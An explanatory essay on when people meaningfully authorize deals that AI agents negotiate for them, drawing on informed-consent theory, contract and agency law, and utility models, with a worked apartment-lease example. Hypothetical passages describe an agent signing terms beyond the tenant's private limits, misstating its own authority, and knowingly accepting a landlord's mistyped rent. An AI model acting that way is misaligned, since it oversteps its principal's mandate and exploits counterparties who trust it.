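# When humans can meaningfully authorize agreements negotiated by AI agents

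## What it means to authorize a deal that someone else negotiated

A negotiating agent is an AI system that makes, answers or accepts offers on behalf of a person or an organization. Companies already use such systems to negotiate supplier contracts, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes firms still working out how much authority to give the software. Versions for private individuals are coming soon. For one week Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a classified-ads market for employees in its San Francisco office, with AI agents representing both sides of each sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the company wanted to learn whether the agents could work out what people want and make deals those people would be happy with. Loupia (2026) reported in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles*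 that by October 2026 Anthropic was asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before releasing negotiating agents of its own.

People have long had lawyers, brokers and relatives negotiate for them. An AI agent can negotiate a deal in seconds, many times a day, and the person whose money is at stake may never see the terms. Courts will often hold that person to the deal anyway. Whether they meaningfully authorized it depends on what they understood, what they decided and whether they could have refused.

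### The parties, and a lease

Suppose a tenant sends an AI agent to negotiate an apartment lease. The tenant is the principal, meaning the person or organization that the agent negotiates for and that the deal will bind. The landlord is the counterparty, a term that also applies if the landlord sends an AI. Three things are negotiable, and the agent gets two possible offers from the landlord.

| | Monthly rent | Lease length | Fee for leaving early |
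| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range under negotiation | $1,800 to $2,200 | 6 to 24 months | 0 to 3 months' rent |
| Offer A | $1,900 | 12 months | 3 months' rent |
| Offer B | $2,040 | 12 months | none |

The tenant also has a reservation value, though perhaps not a very clear one, which is the worst set of terms they would accept rather than have no deal. This is a single number when rent is the only issue, but with three issues it applies to the whole package, because the tenant might accept a given rent with no fee and reject the same rent with a large one.

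"An AI agent is not an agent in law", as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) puts it. Lawyers at the British firm Cripps, in *Artificial acceptance*, prefer to call the AI an instrument through which the user acts. Part of the trouble is that a legal agent works under the principal's control, whereas *AI Agents are not ready* points out that control over an AI agent is spread across model weights, system prompts, tools and safety filters, none of which the user can observe or modify. The tenant therefore relies on a representative whose other instructions they cannot read.

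### Before, at closing and afterwards

The tenant can authorize a lease at three moments.

Before the negotiation, the tenant can give the agent a mandate, a set of instructions and limits. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a minimal mandate as a record that the principal creates by their own act of authorization, from which the agent's behavior on their behalf originates, and which the principal can revoke. A fuller mandate covers goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. A thermostat setting meets the minimal definition because someone charges the device with keeping a room at a certain temperature and can change or clear the setting at will. Unlike a thermostat, an AI agent has to interpret its mandate, and it may interpret it differently from how the principal meant it, which then affects everything the agent does later.

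At closing, the tenant can give approval, which is a decision on a specific deal before it becomes binding. The tenant sees Offer B's actual rent and fee, then accepts or declines the offer.

After the agent has made a deal it had no authority to make, the tenant can still ratify it, which means adopting it as their own. For example, if the tenant ruled out any lease longer than a year but the agent accepted eighteen months, the tenant ratifies the lease by finding out and deciding to keep the apartment on those terms.

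The tenant has different information in each case. The tenant gives a mandate before any terms exist, and so has to think in ranges and possibilities. The tenant gives approval after the terms have been proposed, and can still walk away easily. By the time ratification is an issue, the landlord may have turned away other applicants and the tenant may have packed, which makes it harder to refuse, even where the tenant has every right to.

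Most actual arrangements mix these. In *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (2025), the lawyer Camillia Rida sorts consumer agents into four levels of delegation. At the lowest level, the agent fills the shopping cart and the user authorizes the purchase by explicitly approving it. At the second, the agent renews a subscription within a spending cap. At the third, it books and signs under a permission that third parties can verify, and at the fourth, it chains together comparing, booking and paying across several services. At these three higher levels, nearly all the authorization comes from the mandate. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions already delegate by approving rules rather than every individual act.

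Using an AI agent makes the person's agreement hard to locate, because no single click contains the whole decision. In an ordinary online purchase, the buyer looks at the product, sees the terms in some form and clicks. *Contracting by Agent*, from the American law firm FBT Gibbons, notes that with an AI agent, the user may have given a broad instruction weeks earlier, the system may pick the merchant later, and the terms may appear only at execution.

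### Binding, good and authorized

Whether a lease binds the tenant, whether it is a good lease, and whether the tenant authorized it are separate questions, but people often confuse them.

A deal can bind a person who hasn't fully authorized it. Cripps lawyers read English law as binding users to the terms an AI tool accepts, even terms they never saw, so long as the vendor took reasonable steps to disclose them and they comply with the law. A deal can also be good without being authorized. If the agent signs for a cheaper and nicer apartment in a neighborhood the tenant had refused to consider, the tenant gets a bargain but didn't make the decision. And a person can authorize a bad deal. The tenant who reads Offer A, thinks about the fee and signs has made their own choice, even though they will regret it when they have to move in the fourth month.

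The difference between a good deal and an authorized one matters when reading research on AI negotiators, because agreement rates and money saved are far easier to measure than whether anyone authorized the result. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for personal agents that bargain on a user's behalf, reports the user's gains separately from the agent's loyalty and obedience. To succeed, an agent must reach a deal within its mandate if one exists, and no deal otherwise, without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The benchmark also records the overall agreement rate, but does not treat it as a measure of any of those duties.

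### Two senses of informed consent

People in medicine have had to think harder than people in commerce about what it takes to authorize something, because doctors do irreversible things to patients who only partly understand what is being done. The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986) drew the most useful distinction in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their history of informed consent. They argued that the term has two quite different meanings, which earlier writers had failed to separate.

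In one sense, informed consent is an autonomous authorization. A patient gives it by intentionally authorizing a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. Faden and Beauchamp chose "substantial" because they did not want a standard so high that nobody could meet it.

The most important word here is "authorizes." To authorize is to use whatever right or power one has in the situation to give someone else the right to act, and to take on some responsibility for what they then do. The person has to understand that they are doing this. Patients often merely assent, going along with the doctor's order without giving permission for it, as a child submits to a punishment at school. A tenant who taps "continue" to get past a screen has assented to something, but whether they have authorized an agent to sign a lease depends on whether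 they knew that the tap gave the agent that power.

Other parts of the account also favor delegation. Authorization can be narrow, covering one carefully described procedure, or broad, letting the other person act within general guidelines. A patient could even autonomously authorize a physician to make all treatment decisions. Authorization doesn't depend on where the proposal came from. Faden and Beauchamp rejected the view, then popular, that informed consent requires doctor and patient to decide together. By the same reasoning, a tenant can fully authorize a lease they had no part in negotiating.

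The other sense is effective consent, which is consent that satisfies the institution's rules. Those rules usually regulate the person asking for consent, including what they must disclose, who must witness the signature and how long they must wait. Consent can meet either sense without meeting the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagined a nineteen-year-old, Carol, who gives a kidney to her injured twin after long thought and detailed talks with the surgeons, in a state where the age of consent for surgery is twenty-one. Carol authorizes the operation autonomously, but her consent is not legally effective. An actual North Carolina statute allowed the reverse, because a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient had not.

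They argued that consent rules should be judged by the autonomous sense of consent. Other things equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer genuine ones and lets through fewer that are only formal. They allowed that people setting the rules must also consider cost, fairness to professionals and the patient's welfare, but anyone who wants to depart from the standard must justify doing so.

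A person meaningfully authorizes a negotiated deal when they intentionally decide to be bound by it, understand what matters about it, and could have refused. This extends the concept of informed consent. Faden and Beauchamp confined that term to medicine and research on historical grounds, but they accepted that the concept could be stretched to any substantially autonomous authorization, and they considered "hiring an agent" among their everyday examples. An "approve" button, a log entry and a confirmation email are evidence of effective consent, but a firm can have all three from a person who understood nothing. Thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 reached a similar view about supervising AI agents generally. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that placing a human nominally "in the loop" is not enough; the person needs real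 power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, and the authority to act on them.

*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges autonomous authorization as the test even in clinical research, where the test is most established, and proposes fairness of the transaction as the alternative. This idea has some appeal in commerce, where a landlord cannot know what a tenant is thinking but needs to know whether there is a lease. That need is a good reason to have a standard of effective consent, but a weaker reason to think that effective consent is all we should want.

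### Contracts nobody reads

A skeptic could object that this standard is far too demanding. People sign contracts they haven't read every day, and hardly anyone thinks those contracts are void. *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (Hillman and Rachlinski, 2002) cites an estimate that standard forms make up ninety-nine percent of paper contracts, and takes it as settled that consumers do not read them. Not reading is often sensible, because the form is long, the clerk cannot change it, and the risks it covers are unlikely. If signing an unread form counts as valid consent, the skeptic would say, then signing a lease that an AI agent has at least read ought to count as better consent.

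The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn gave the classic defense of the unread form in 1960. He conceded that nobody assents to the particular clauses of the boilerplate (the preprinted standard terms). The signer specifically assents to the "few dickered terms", which the parties haggled over, and to the broad type of transaction. The signer also gives a "blanket assent" to any other terms on the form that are "not unreasonable or indecent" and that do not destroy the meaning of the dickered terms. Hillman and Rachlinski describe this as a kind of delegation, in which the signer leaves the drafting of reasonable details to the business, much as a car buyer leaves the choice of parts to the manufacturer.

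Barnett's *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002) argues that people object to form contracts because they think of a contract as a promise, and a promisor would need to know what they are promising. If a contract rests instead on the parties outwardly showing that they intend to be legally bound, Barnett argues, form contracts are entirely legitimate, though some of their terms may deserve a judge's scrutiny.

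Most people's intuitions seem to agree. A review in the online law journal Jotwell describes experiments in which Joanna Demaree-Cotton and Roseanna Sommers asked people to judge consent to sex, medical treatment and a police search. Participants tended to call consent valid if the person was capable of a free and rational decision, whether or not they had made one. For example, they tended to accept consent to elective surgery even when it was given on impulse or without the relevant information. The reviewer warns against applying these findings directly to unread contracts, and adds that what people think does not settle what the law should be.

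Llewellyn's wording already contains the reply to the skeptic, because it limits blanket assent roughly to terms the signer could reasonably expect. American courts have set that limit through several doctrines. They can strike down unconscionable terms, usually because the process was deficient and the result oppressive. Under section 211(3) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a term is not part of the agreement if the business had reason to believe the customer would not have signed knowing it was there. In insurance cases especially, courts have enforced what the customer reasonably expected over the policy's wording. In 1975, for example, the Iowa Supreme Court considered a policy that defined burglary to require visible marks of forced entry on the outside of the building. It held that a buyer of burglary insurance would expect cover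 without the marks.

It is unclear how firmly courts enforce this limit. Hoffman (2025) notes in *Consumers’ Unreasonable Textual Expectations* that lawyers long thought section 211 had almost no practical effect, until the newer Restatement of Consumer Contracts revived the idea that standard terms should match the consumer's reasonable expectations. Scholars also disagree about the principle. Ching (2024), in *What We Consent to When We Consent to Form Contracts*, finds views ranging from consent to everything except radically unexpected terms to consent only to terms the parties specifically negotiated, and proposes another view, that the signer consents to pay the market price.

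None of this changes for much of the tenant's lease when an AI does the bargaining, because the clauses about noise, keys and late payment are boilerplate no matter who negotiates the rent. The agent might even improve the tenant's position, since it can read what the tenant will not. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* raises the prospect of consumer agents that automatically decline unwanted data terms, and of companies inventing new ways to keep their advantage. A tenant who uses such an agent should still keep the protection against surprise. Rida argues that, under European law, the benchmark stays human and nobody can demand expertise of consumers just because software is helping them.

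The analogy fails for the dickered terms. Llewellyn could treat them as the core of the contract because the signer had haggled over them and knew what they were. When the agent haggles over the rent, lease length and fee, the tenant may not know what was agreed. Blanket assent doesn't solve this, since it covers only the details around a core that the person has specifically accepted. The tenant has to give that specific assent through the mandate, an approval, or ratification after the fact.

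A mandate can authorize a deal in advance. If a customer can leave the fine print to the seller, a tenant can surely leave the choice between two leases to their own agent. But the limit on blanket assent should also apply to mandates, so that a mandate authorizes only the results its author could reasonably have expected, not everything its wording allows. Suppose the tenant's mandate allowed any early-exit fee from zero to three months' rent, and the agent accepted Offer A. On Barnett's theory, a tenant who knowingly gave the agent power to sign has shown an intention to be bound. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, it also matters whether the tenant understood, when setting that range, that the agent might accept a three-month fee in exchange for a lower rent, and meant to leave that trade to the agent. A tenant who left the range at "0 to 3" because the app had already filled it in probably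 did not.

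## When an AI's agreement legally binds the person it acts for

Suppose the tenant's agent accepts Offer A, the tenant moves out in the fourth month, and the landlord sues for the three-month fee. The landlord has to show that a program's acceptance can form a contract, and that this acceptance counts as the tenant's own act, which lawyers call attribution. The tenant can then raise a defense, for example that the landlord knew something had gone wrong. Legislators settled the first point decades ago, for much simpler software, but attribution and the defenses are harder.

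### Contracts that no human reviewed

The main American rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Minnesota's version, *Sec. 325L.14* of the Minnesota Statutes (2025), two parties' programs, which the statute calls electronic agents, can form a contract between the parties even if no human knew what the programs were doing or checked the terms. A person can also form a contract by dealing with the other side's program, for example by doing something that they are free to refuse to do and that they know, or have reason to know, will cause the program to complete the transaction.

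That example comes close to Faden and Beauchamp's account of authorization, since it mentions both knowledge and the freedom to refuse. However, it covers only a human dealing with a machine. If the landlord also uses an AI, the rule for two programs applies, which doesn't require anyone to have known anything about the deal.

Section 9 of UETA, not Section 14, addresses whether the agent was acting for this particular tenant. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act. The drafters explained in their comments that a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, which they regarded as a tool. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously and not just automatically, and left it to the courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

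The federal statute, E-SIGN, is more cautious. Its section 101(h), codified as section 7001(h) in the U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (2010), prevents courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it. This holds only "so long as the action" of the electronic agent "is legally attributable to the person to be bound." Congress did not define "legally attributable", so courts have to look elsewhere, usually to state law.

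Article 12 of the United Nations (2005) convention on electronic communications in contracts sets a similar rule for international trade. A contract between two automated systems, or between a system and a person, is not invalid on the "sole ground" that no human reviewed each action or the resulting contract. A party can still raise any other objection, including fraud, incapacity and mistake. The convention applies only where the parties have their places of business in different countries, and it excludes purchases for personal or household use, so it would not affect the tenant.

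### Attribution, and outcomes nobody expected

The Model Law on Automated Contracting contains the fullest treatment of attribution. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted it in July 2024. It is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with an official guide, which makes clear that the drafters had AI systems in mind.

Article 5 repeats the rule that a contract does not fail merely because no human reviewed it. Under Article 7, a system's actions are attributed by any procedure the parties have agreed on, such as one in a trading platform's rules. If they haven't agreed on one, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what kind of contract it was and what is normal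 in the trade. This applies even if the user is unaware of what the system is doing, and the court doesn't need to determine what the user was actually thinking.

For the tenant's agent, these factors may conflict. The company that supplies the agent controls most of its settings, but the tenant switched it on and gets the apartment. A court would probably hold the tenant, rather than the company, to the agreement. The Model Law leaves any claim the tenant has against the company to other law. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) expect suppliers' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms usually do.

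Article 7 also provides that an unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to defeat attribution. A party surprised by its system's action must seek relief elsewhere, such as under the ordinary law of mistake or under article 8, which is optional for countries that enact the Model Law. If a party could not reasonably have expected its system's action, article 8 stops the other party from relying on that action, provided the other party knew or ought to have known that the first party did not expect it.

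If the agent means to accept Offer B but agrees to a rent of $20,400 instead of $2,040, the landlord could not hold the tenant to that rent, because the tenant could not reasonably have expected it and any landlord would realize that. But if the tenant privately ruled out any lease longer than a year and the agent accepts eighteen months, article 8 does not protect the tenant. The second condition fails because the landlord was offering leases of up to two years and has no reason to suspect anything.

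Even the first condition may be hard to satisfy. It depends on what the tenant could reasonably have expected, and according to the guide, information available to the user about how the system works may be relevant. The more widely people know that AI agents sometimes ignore their instructions, the easier it is to argue that a reasonable user should expect this. A warning in the app that "your agent may make mistakes" might therefore weaken the tenant's claim to have been surprised, as well as limit the supplier's liability.

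The parties can also agree to exclude article 8. UNCITRAL encourages businesses to allocate the risk of unexpected outputs in their agreements, which makes sense when both sides are firms with lawyers. But a rental platform could do the same in its standard terms, and few tenants would notice.

### A tool or something like an agent

All of these texts treat the software as a tool, as does the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the 2006 summary of American agency law that judges often follow. Under the Restatement, principals and agents must be persons, so a computer program can be neither. Programs are, at present, instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are the same as for any other malfunctioning instrument.

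The alternative is to treat the software as something like an agent with limited authority. In their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that the tool view puts too much risk on users, who answer for every output, however bizarre. Under the law of agency, a user would answer only for what the program had, or appeared to have, authority to do, and third parties would bear some of the risk of dealing with a program that was obviously exceeding its authority. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain has more recently urged people "to take seriously the word agent in its legal and social sense."

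Deven Desai, a law professor, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, reject this. They point out that an agency relationship begins when both sides agree to it, and software cannot agree to anything. Agency law also controls agents largely by making them pay for misconduct. In one example from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), someone tells a human assistant to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery and the assistant spends $150. If that exceeds the assistant's authority, the assistant owes the extra $50. An AI agent has no money and doesn't fear a lawsuit, so someone else has to bear the loss.

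They also worry that companies would use the word "agent" to avoid responsibility, as Air Canada has already tried to do. In 2022, the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives, including the chatbot, told customers. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that idea and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's answers.

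In *Moffatt*, the tribunal awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not decide whether the chatbot had made a contract, so the case does not prove that an AI's promises are binding, though people often cite it for that. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts. The airline had chosen and deployed the chatbot itself, so holding it responsible is easier to justify than holding a tenant responsible for the actions of another company's product.

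Desai and Riedl would use agency law only as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They rely heavily on APIs, the interfaces through which programs place orders with other programs. They argue that fears of an agent accidentally ordering a thousand pizzas are overblown, because an agent can buy only what a seller's system allows. This seems right about the pizzas, but it wouldn't prevent the eighteen-month lease, which is a normal transaction for the landlord and gives the landlord's system no reason to reject it.

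Kolt (2026) takes the agency framework more seriously, using it to identify problems of hidden information, discretion and loyalty. But Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that operate very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Like Desai and Riedl, Kolt does not think a court can simply apply the rules for human agents to software. They differ more over the solution. Desai and Riedl favor technical controls and better training of the models, while Kolt favors broader principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability.

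A third possibility is that the software is a tool but the company running it is a legal agent. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, consider this for American companies whose AI systems make purchases for customers. A court would look at how the customer set up the system and the terms they agreed to. If it found an agency relationship, the company would owe the customer a fiduciary duty, one of the strictest duties in law. This would suit the tenant, because the company has money and fears lawsuits. Stern and Greenwood note that, for the same reason, some companies may prefer to structure the relationship so that they are independent contractors.

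### What the landlord can rely on

Private instructions do not necessarily protect a principal, even when the agent is human. Suppose the tenant hires a broker, introduces the broker to the landlord as "the person handling this for me", and privately forbids any lease over a year. If the broker signs for eighteen months, the broker lacks actual authority, which would require a reasonable belief that the tenant had permitted the longer lease. The lease can still bind the tenant because the broker had apparent authority, which exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal because of something the principal said or did.

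The rule exists because the landlord can't see the tenant's instructions, whereas the tenant chose the broker and could have told the landlord about the limit. Without the rule, a tenant could also cheat by enforcing the leases they liked and producing a secret instruction to escape the others. Desai and Riedl note that third parties could then never rely on agents, so agents would be of little use to their principals.

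Stern and Greenwood expect apparent authority to matter for AI agents because people dealing with an agent see how it behaves but not what its user told it. The tool view and the agency view produce the same result in most but not all cases.

| What happened | If the AI is a tool | If agency rules apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent breaks a private limit, and the landlord has no reason to know | The lease binds the tenant | The lease binds the tenant if the tenant made the agent appear authorized |
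| The agent breaks a limit that the landlord knew about | The lease probably does not bind the tenant | The lease does not bind the tenant |
| The agent falsely claims it may sign for two years, and nothing else suggests so | The claim counts as the tenant's own statement | The claim alone does not create authority |

Agency law and the tool view treat the false claim in the last row differently. A human agent cannot create apparent authority just by asserting it, because the landlord's belief in that authority has to come from the principal. On a strict tool view, whatever the AI outputs is the tenant's own statement. Language models can confidently misdescribe what they are allowed to do, and the tenant would have to answer for those errors. A court could soften this by holding that no reasonable landlord would believe an AI's description of its own powers, but it would then be applying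 something very like agency law.

Publishing the limit may help the tenant. If the agent's first message links to a page, controlled by the tenant, that excludes leases longer than a year, a landlord who agrees to eighteen months will struggle to claim they didn't know. But some limits are worth keeping secret, because a tenant who reveals the highest rent they would pay is likely to end up paying it.

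### Whose knowledge counts

Contract law often depends on what a party knew. For example, a party who knows that the other side is mistaken about a term usually can't take advantage of the mistake. But two programs can make a deal when no person involved is aware of it.

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using software. In April 2017 a maintenance failure at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside market prices, and most of the usual orders disappeared. The exchange's software then calculated that some customers trading with borrowed funds no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program lacked market data, though the market price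 was about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, because the customers would never have agreed to that price if they had known, and B2C2 was trying to profit from their error. No human on either side knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge and intentions mattered. The majority chose B2C2's programmer, because the program was deterministic. It always produced the same output from the same input, so it did only what the programmer had written. The majority asked whether the programmer had set the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken person would ever accept it, and intending to exploit such a mistake. They considered what the programmer knew from the time of writing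 the program until the trades, and found no such knowledge.

The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract, so the trades stood. Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that a reasonable trader who learned of the circumstances would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that the law should have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades.

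The majority's approach works tolerably well for a program in which a person typed in the price. It is much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote the rule that produces the model's answers. This is probably a bigger problem than randomness, since it would remain even if the model gave the same answer every time. The trial judge had already left open whether the law would need to develop for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own.

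Suppose a landlord mistypes the rent as $190 instead of $1,900. The tenant's AI agent records in its working notes that the figure is probably a typing error, and accepts within a second. Neither the tenant nor the engineers who trained the model know about the error. If a court considers only what these people knew, it will conclude that nobody on the tenant's side knew of the mistake. But if a human broker had noticed the same error, the law would generally treat the broker's knowledge as the tenant's. It would be strange if the tenant could keep the bargain only because the negotiator was a machine.

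A court could avoid this result by treating the agent's notes as a record of the tenant's own knowledge, which again comes close to treating the software as an agent. Or it could follow Mance and consider what a reasonable person would have realized. Mance's approach seems easier to defend because it doesn't require the court to decide whether a model knows anything. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule that would determine a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation, but they dropped it and left the matter to judges.

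### How German law gets there

German law starts from a different concept but reaches a similar result. A contract requires matching declarations of intent, which raises the question of how someone can declare an intention about terms they have never seen. The Federal Court of Justice answered it in 2012, after a traveler booked two flights online and typed "still unknown" in the name fields for the second passenger. The airline's system accepted the booking and charged for both seats. The court held that the declaration comes from the person or company using the computer system, not from the system, and that its meaning depends on how a human recipient could fairly understand it rather than how the software would process it. It therefore found no contract for the second seat.

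Software cannot be a representative under the German Civil Code either, because a representative needs at least limited legal capacity. Some German scholars instead compare the user of an autonomous system to a person who signs a blank form and gives it to someone else to complete. If the other person fills it in against instructions, the signer is generally still responsible to a recipient who relied on it in good faith, because the signer chose to create that risk. German law lets people undo some declarations made by mistake, but they usually have to compensate the other side for relying on them.

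### Reform since 2025

Official reformers have mostly tried to adapt existing contract law rather than create a new legal status for AI. In 2025 the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model rules for Europe, adopted Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts, which concern people in the tenant's position. For businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out standard clauses that firms could put in their contracts, but the May 2026 draft does not yet have the institute's approval. Clauses like these could matter a good deal, because whatever the parties have agreed about attribution and unexpected outputs takes priority under the UNCITRAL Model Law.

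In England and Wales, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in 2021 that existing law could accommodate contracts written in or performed by code. It was less certain in a July 2025 discussion paper on AI. The paper describes how autonomous systems could cause losses for which no person is liable, and raises legal personality for some AI systems as a radical option, but makes no proposals for reform. Legal personality would help the landlord little unless the AI also had assets or insurance to pay a judgment.

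### Bound without having decided

Under nearly all of these rules, the tenant's decision to use the agent is the one that matters. The landlord usually doesn't have to show that the tenant chose, saw or even imagined the terms. Even a result the tenant could not reasonably have expected can bind them, unless the landlord had reason to know it was unexpected or the tenant has some other defense. A tenant can therefore be bound by terms they didn't understand well enough to authorize, because enforceability depends largely on what the landlord could see.

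There is a good case for this, because somebody has to bear the loss when an agent goes wrong, and it should often be the person who chose to use the agent rather than the person who happened to deal with it. But this argument is only about who should bear the loss. It would be just as strong if the tenant had switched the agent on and authorized nothing else.

Suppose the tenant types "find me a nice place downtown for around $2,000 and sign for it", and the agent signs a two-year lease with a three-month exit fee. The tenant had thought about the rent and the neighborhood, but never considered the length of the lease or the fee. The lease is probably binding unless housing or consumer law protects the tenant. The rules on attribution did not require anyone to ask the tenant about either term before the agent signed.

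## Telling the agent what you want

A tenant who asks for "a nice place downtown for around $2,000" has given the agent only a rough idea of what to look for. The agent still has to choose between Offer A, at $1,900 a month with a three-month fee for leaving early, and Offer B, at $2,040 with no fee. Adding a firm limit of $2,050 wouldn't help, because both offers are below it. To choose as the tenant would, the agent needs to know how much extra rent the tenant would pay to avoid the fee.

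### Limits and trade-offs

Adding more limits only helps up to a point. The tenant could rule out any fee above one month's rent, which would leave only Offer B. But the agent would also have to refuse a lease at $1,800 with a two-month fee, which the tenant might prefer to either offer. A limit applies no matter what the tenant would get in return, so it suits terms the tenant can't or won't trade on, such as a rent they can't afford. For everything else, the agent needs to know what trade-offs the tenant would make.

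People don't always make clear whether a number is a strict limit or a target. A tenant who says "around $2,000" could mean the most they will pay or what they hope to pay. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), language models play the users whom negotiating agents represent. These simulated users are instructed not to turn a soft target into a strict limit, so missing a target isn't enough reason for them to reject a deal. Real tenants get no such instructions, and an agent given a number has to guess which kind it is.

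Ranking the issues is easier for the tenant, but a ranking doesn't show how much the tenant would give up on one issue to gain on another. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), where language models negotiate over a car, the prompts label each preference critical, important or flexible and instruct the agents to concede on flexible items to win on critical ones. A tenant could label rent critical, the fee important and the length flexible, but the agent couldn't determine from those labels whether avoiding the fee is worth $140 a month.

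### A model of what the tenant wants

The simplest way to write down trade-offs is an additive utility function:

U(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is a complete offer and xᵢ is its term on issue i, such as a rent of $1,900. The function vᵢ scores that term from 0 (worst for the tenant) to 1 (best). The weight wᵢ is the importance of issue i, and the weights add up to 1. Each score is multiplied by its weight, and Σ means that the results are added up. The total, U(x), is the offer's utility to the tenant.

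In the lease example, each score changes in a straight line across the range under negotiation. A rent of $1,800 scores 1 and $2,200 scores 0, so $1,900 scores 0.75. This tenant wants a short lease, so six months scores 1 and two years scores 0. No exit fee scores 1 and a three-month fee scores 0.

The tenant's true weights are 0.5 for rent, 0.2 for length and 0.3 for the fee. But in a short interview the tenant talks mostly about rent, so the agent guesses 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

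| | Rent score | Length score | Fee score | Utility with the tenant's true weights | Utility with the agent's guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer A | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.508 | 0.667 |
| Offer B | 0.40 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.633 | 0.487 |

For example, Offer A's utility with the true weights is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.667 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.508. The agent signs Offer A, although the tenant prefers Offer B.

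With the tenant's true weights, $400 of monthly rent is worth 0.5 and avoiding the fee is worth 0.3, so the tenant would pay up to $240 a month more to avoid it. Under the agent's guessed weights, that figure is only $50, and the landlord is asking $140. Signing Offer A lowers the tenant's utility by 0.125, as much as an extra $100 a month in rent would. But nothing about the lease looks wrong, because it is within the limit and cheaper than the alternative.

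The weights also depend on the ranges. A weight of 0.5 on rent means that the difference between $2,200 and $1,800 accounts for half of everything at stake. If the landlord would only negotiate between $1,950 and $2,050, the same tenant's weight on rent would fall to 0.2. Asking "how important is rent to you?" therefore doesn't help much, and it is better to ask how much more rent the tenant would pay to get some other specific thing.

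The tenant needs a limit as well as weights. With the true weights, a six-month lease at $2,150 with no fee scores 0.563, which beats Offer A. But if the tenant cannot pay more than $2,050, no flexibility on the other terms will make up for the higher rent.

The additive model also assumes that the value of one term doesn't depend on the others, which isn't quite true of leases. An exit fee matters more in a two-year lease than in a six-month one. Covering every such dependence is impractical, because even with rents in $10 steps and whole months there are more than 3,000 possible leases. *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models* (2019) points out that a user can't work out and communicate all the dependencies beforehand, and that many could be irrelevant because they involve outcomes the other side would never accept.

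### What one more question is worth

The agent may be unsure of its guess. Suppose it gives 40% probability to the tenant's true weights and 60% to its own guess. Offer A then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0.508 + 0.6 × 0.667 = 0.603, and Offer B has 0.545. If the agent has to choose without asking the tenant, it signs Offer A.

The agent could instead ask a question that reveals which weights are right, such as "would you pay $140 a month more to be able to leave without a fee?" It expects that it would then sign Offer B 40% of the time and Offer A the rest, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 0.633 + 0.6 × 0.667 = 0.653. This is 0.05 higher than without asking, so the agent should ask if the bother of answering lowers the tenant's utility by less than 0.05. That amount is equivalent to between $25 and $40 a month in rent, depending on which weights are right, and few tenants would pay that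 much to avoid one question.

Asking the tenant about lease length, by contrast, would not help here, because both offers are for twelve months. The agent would understand the tenant more accurately but would still sign the same lease.

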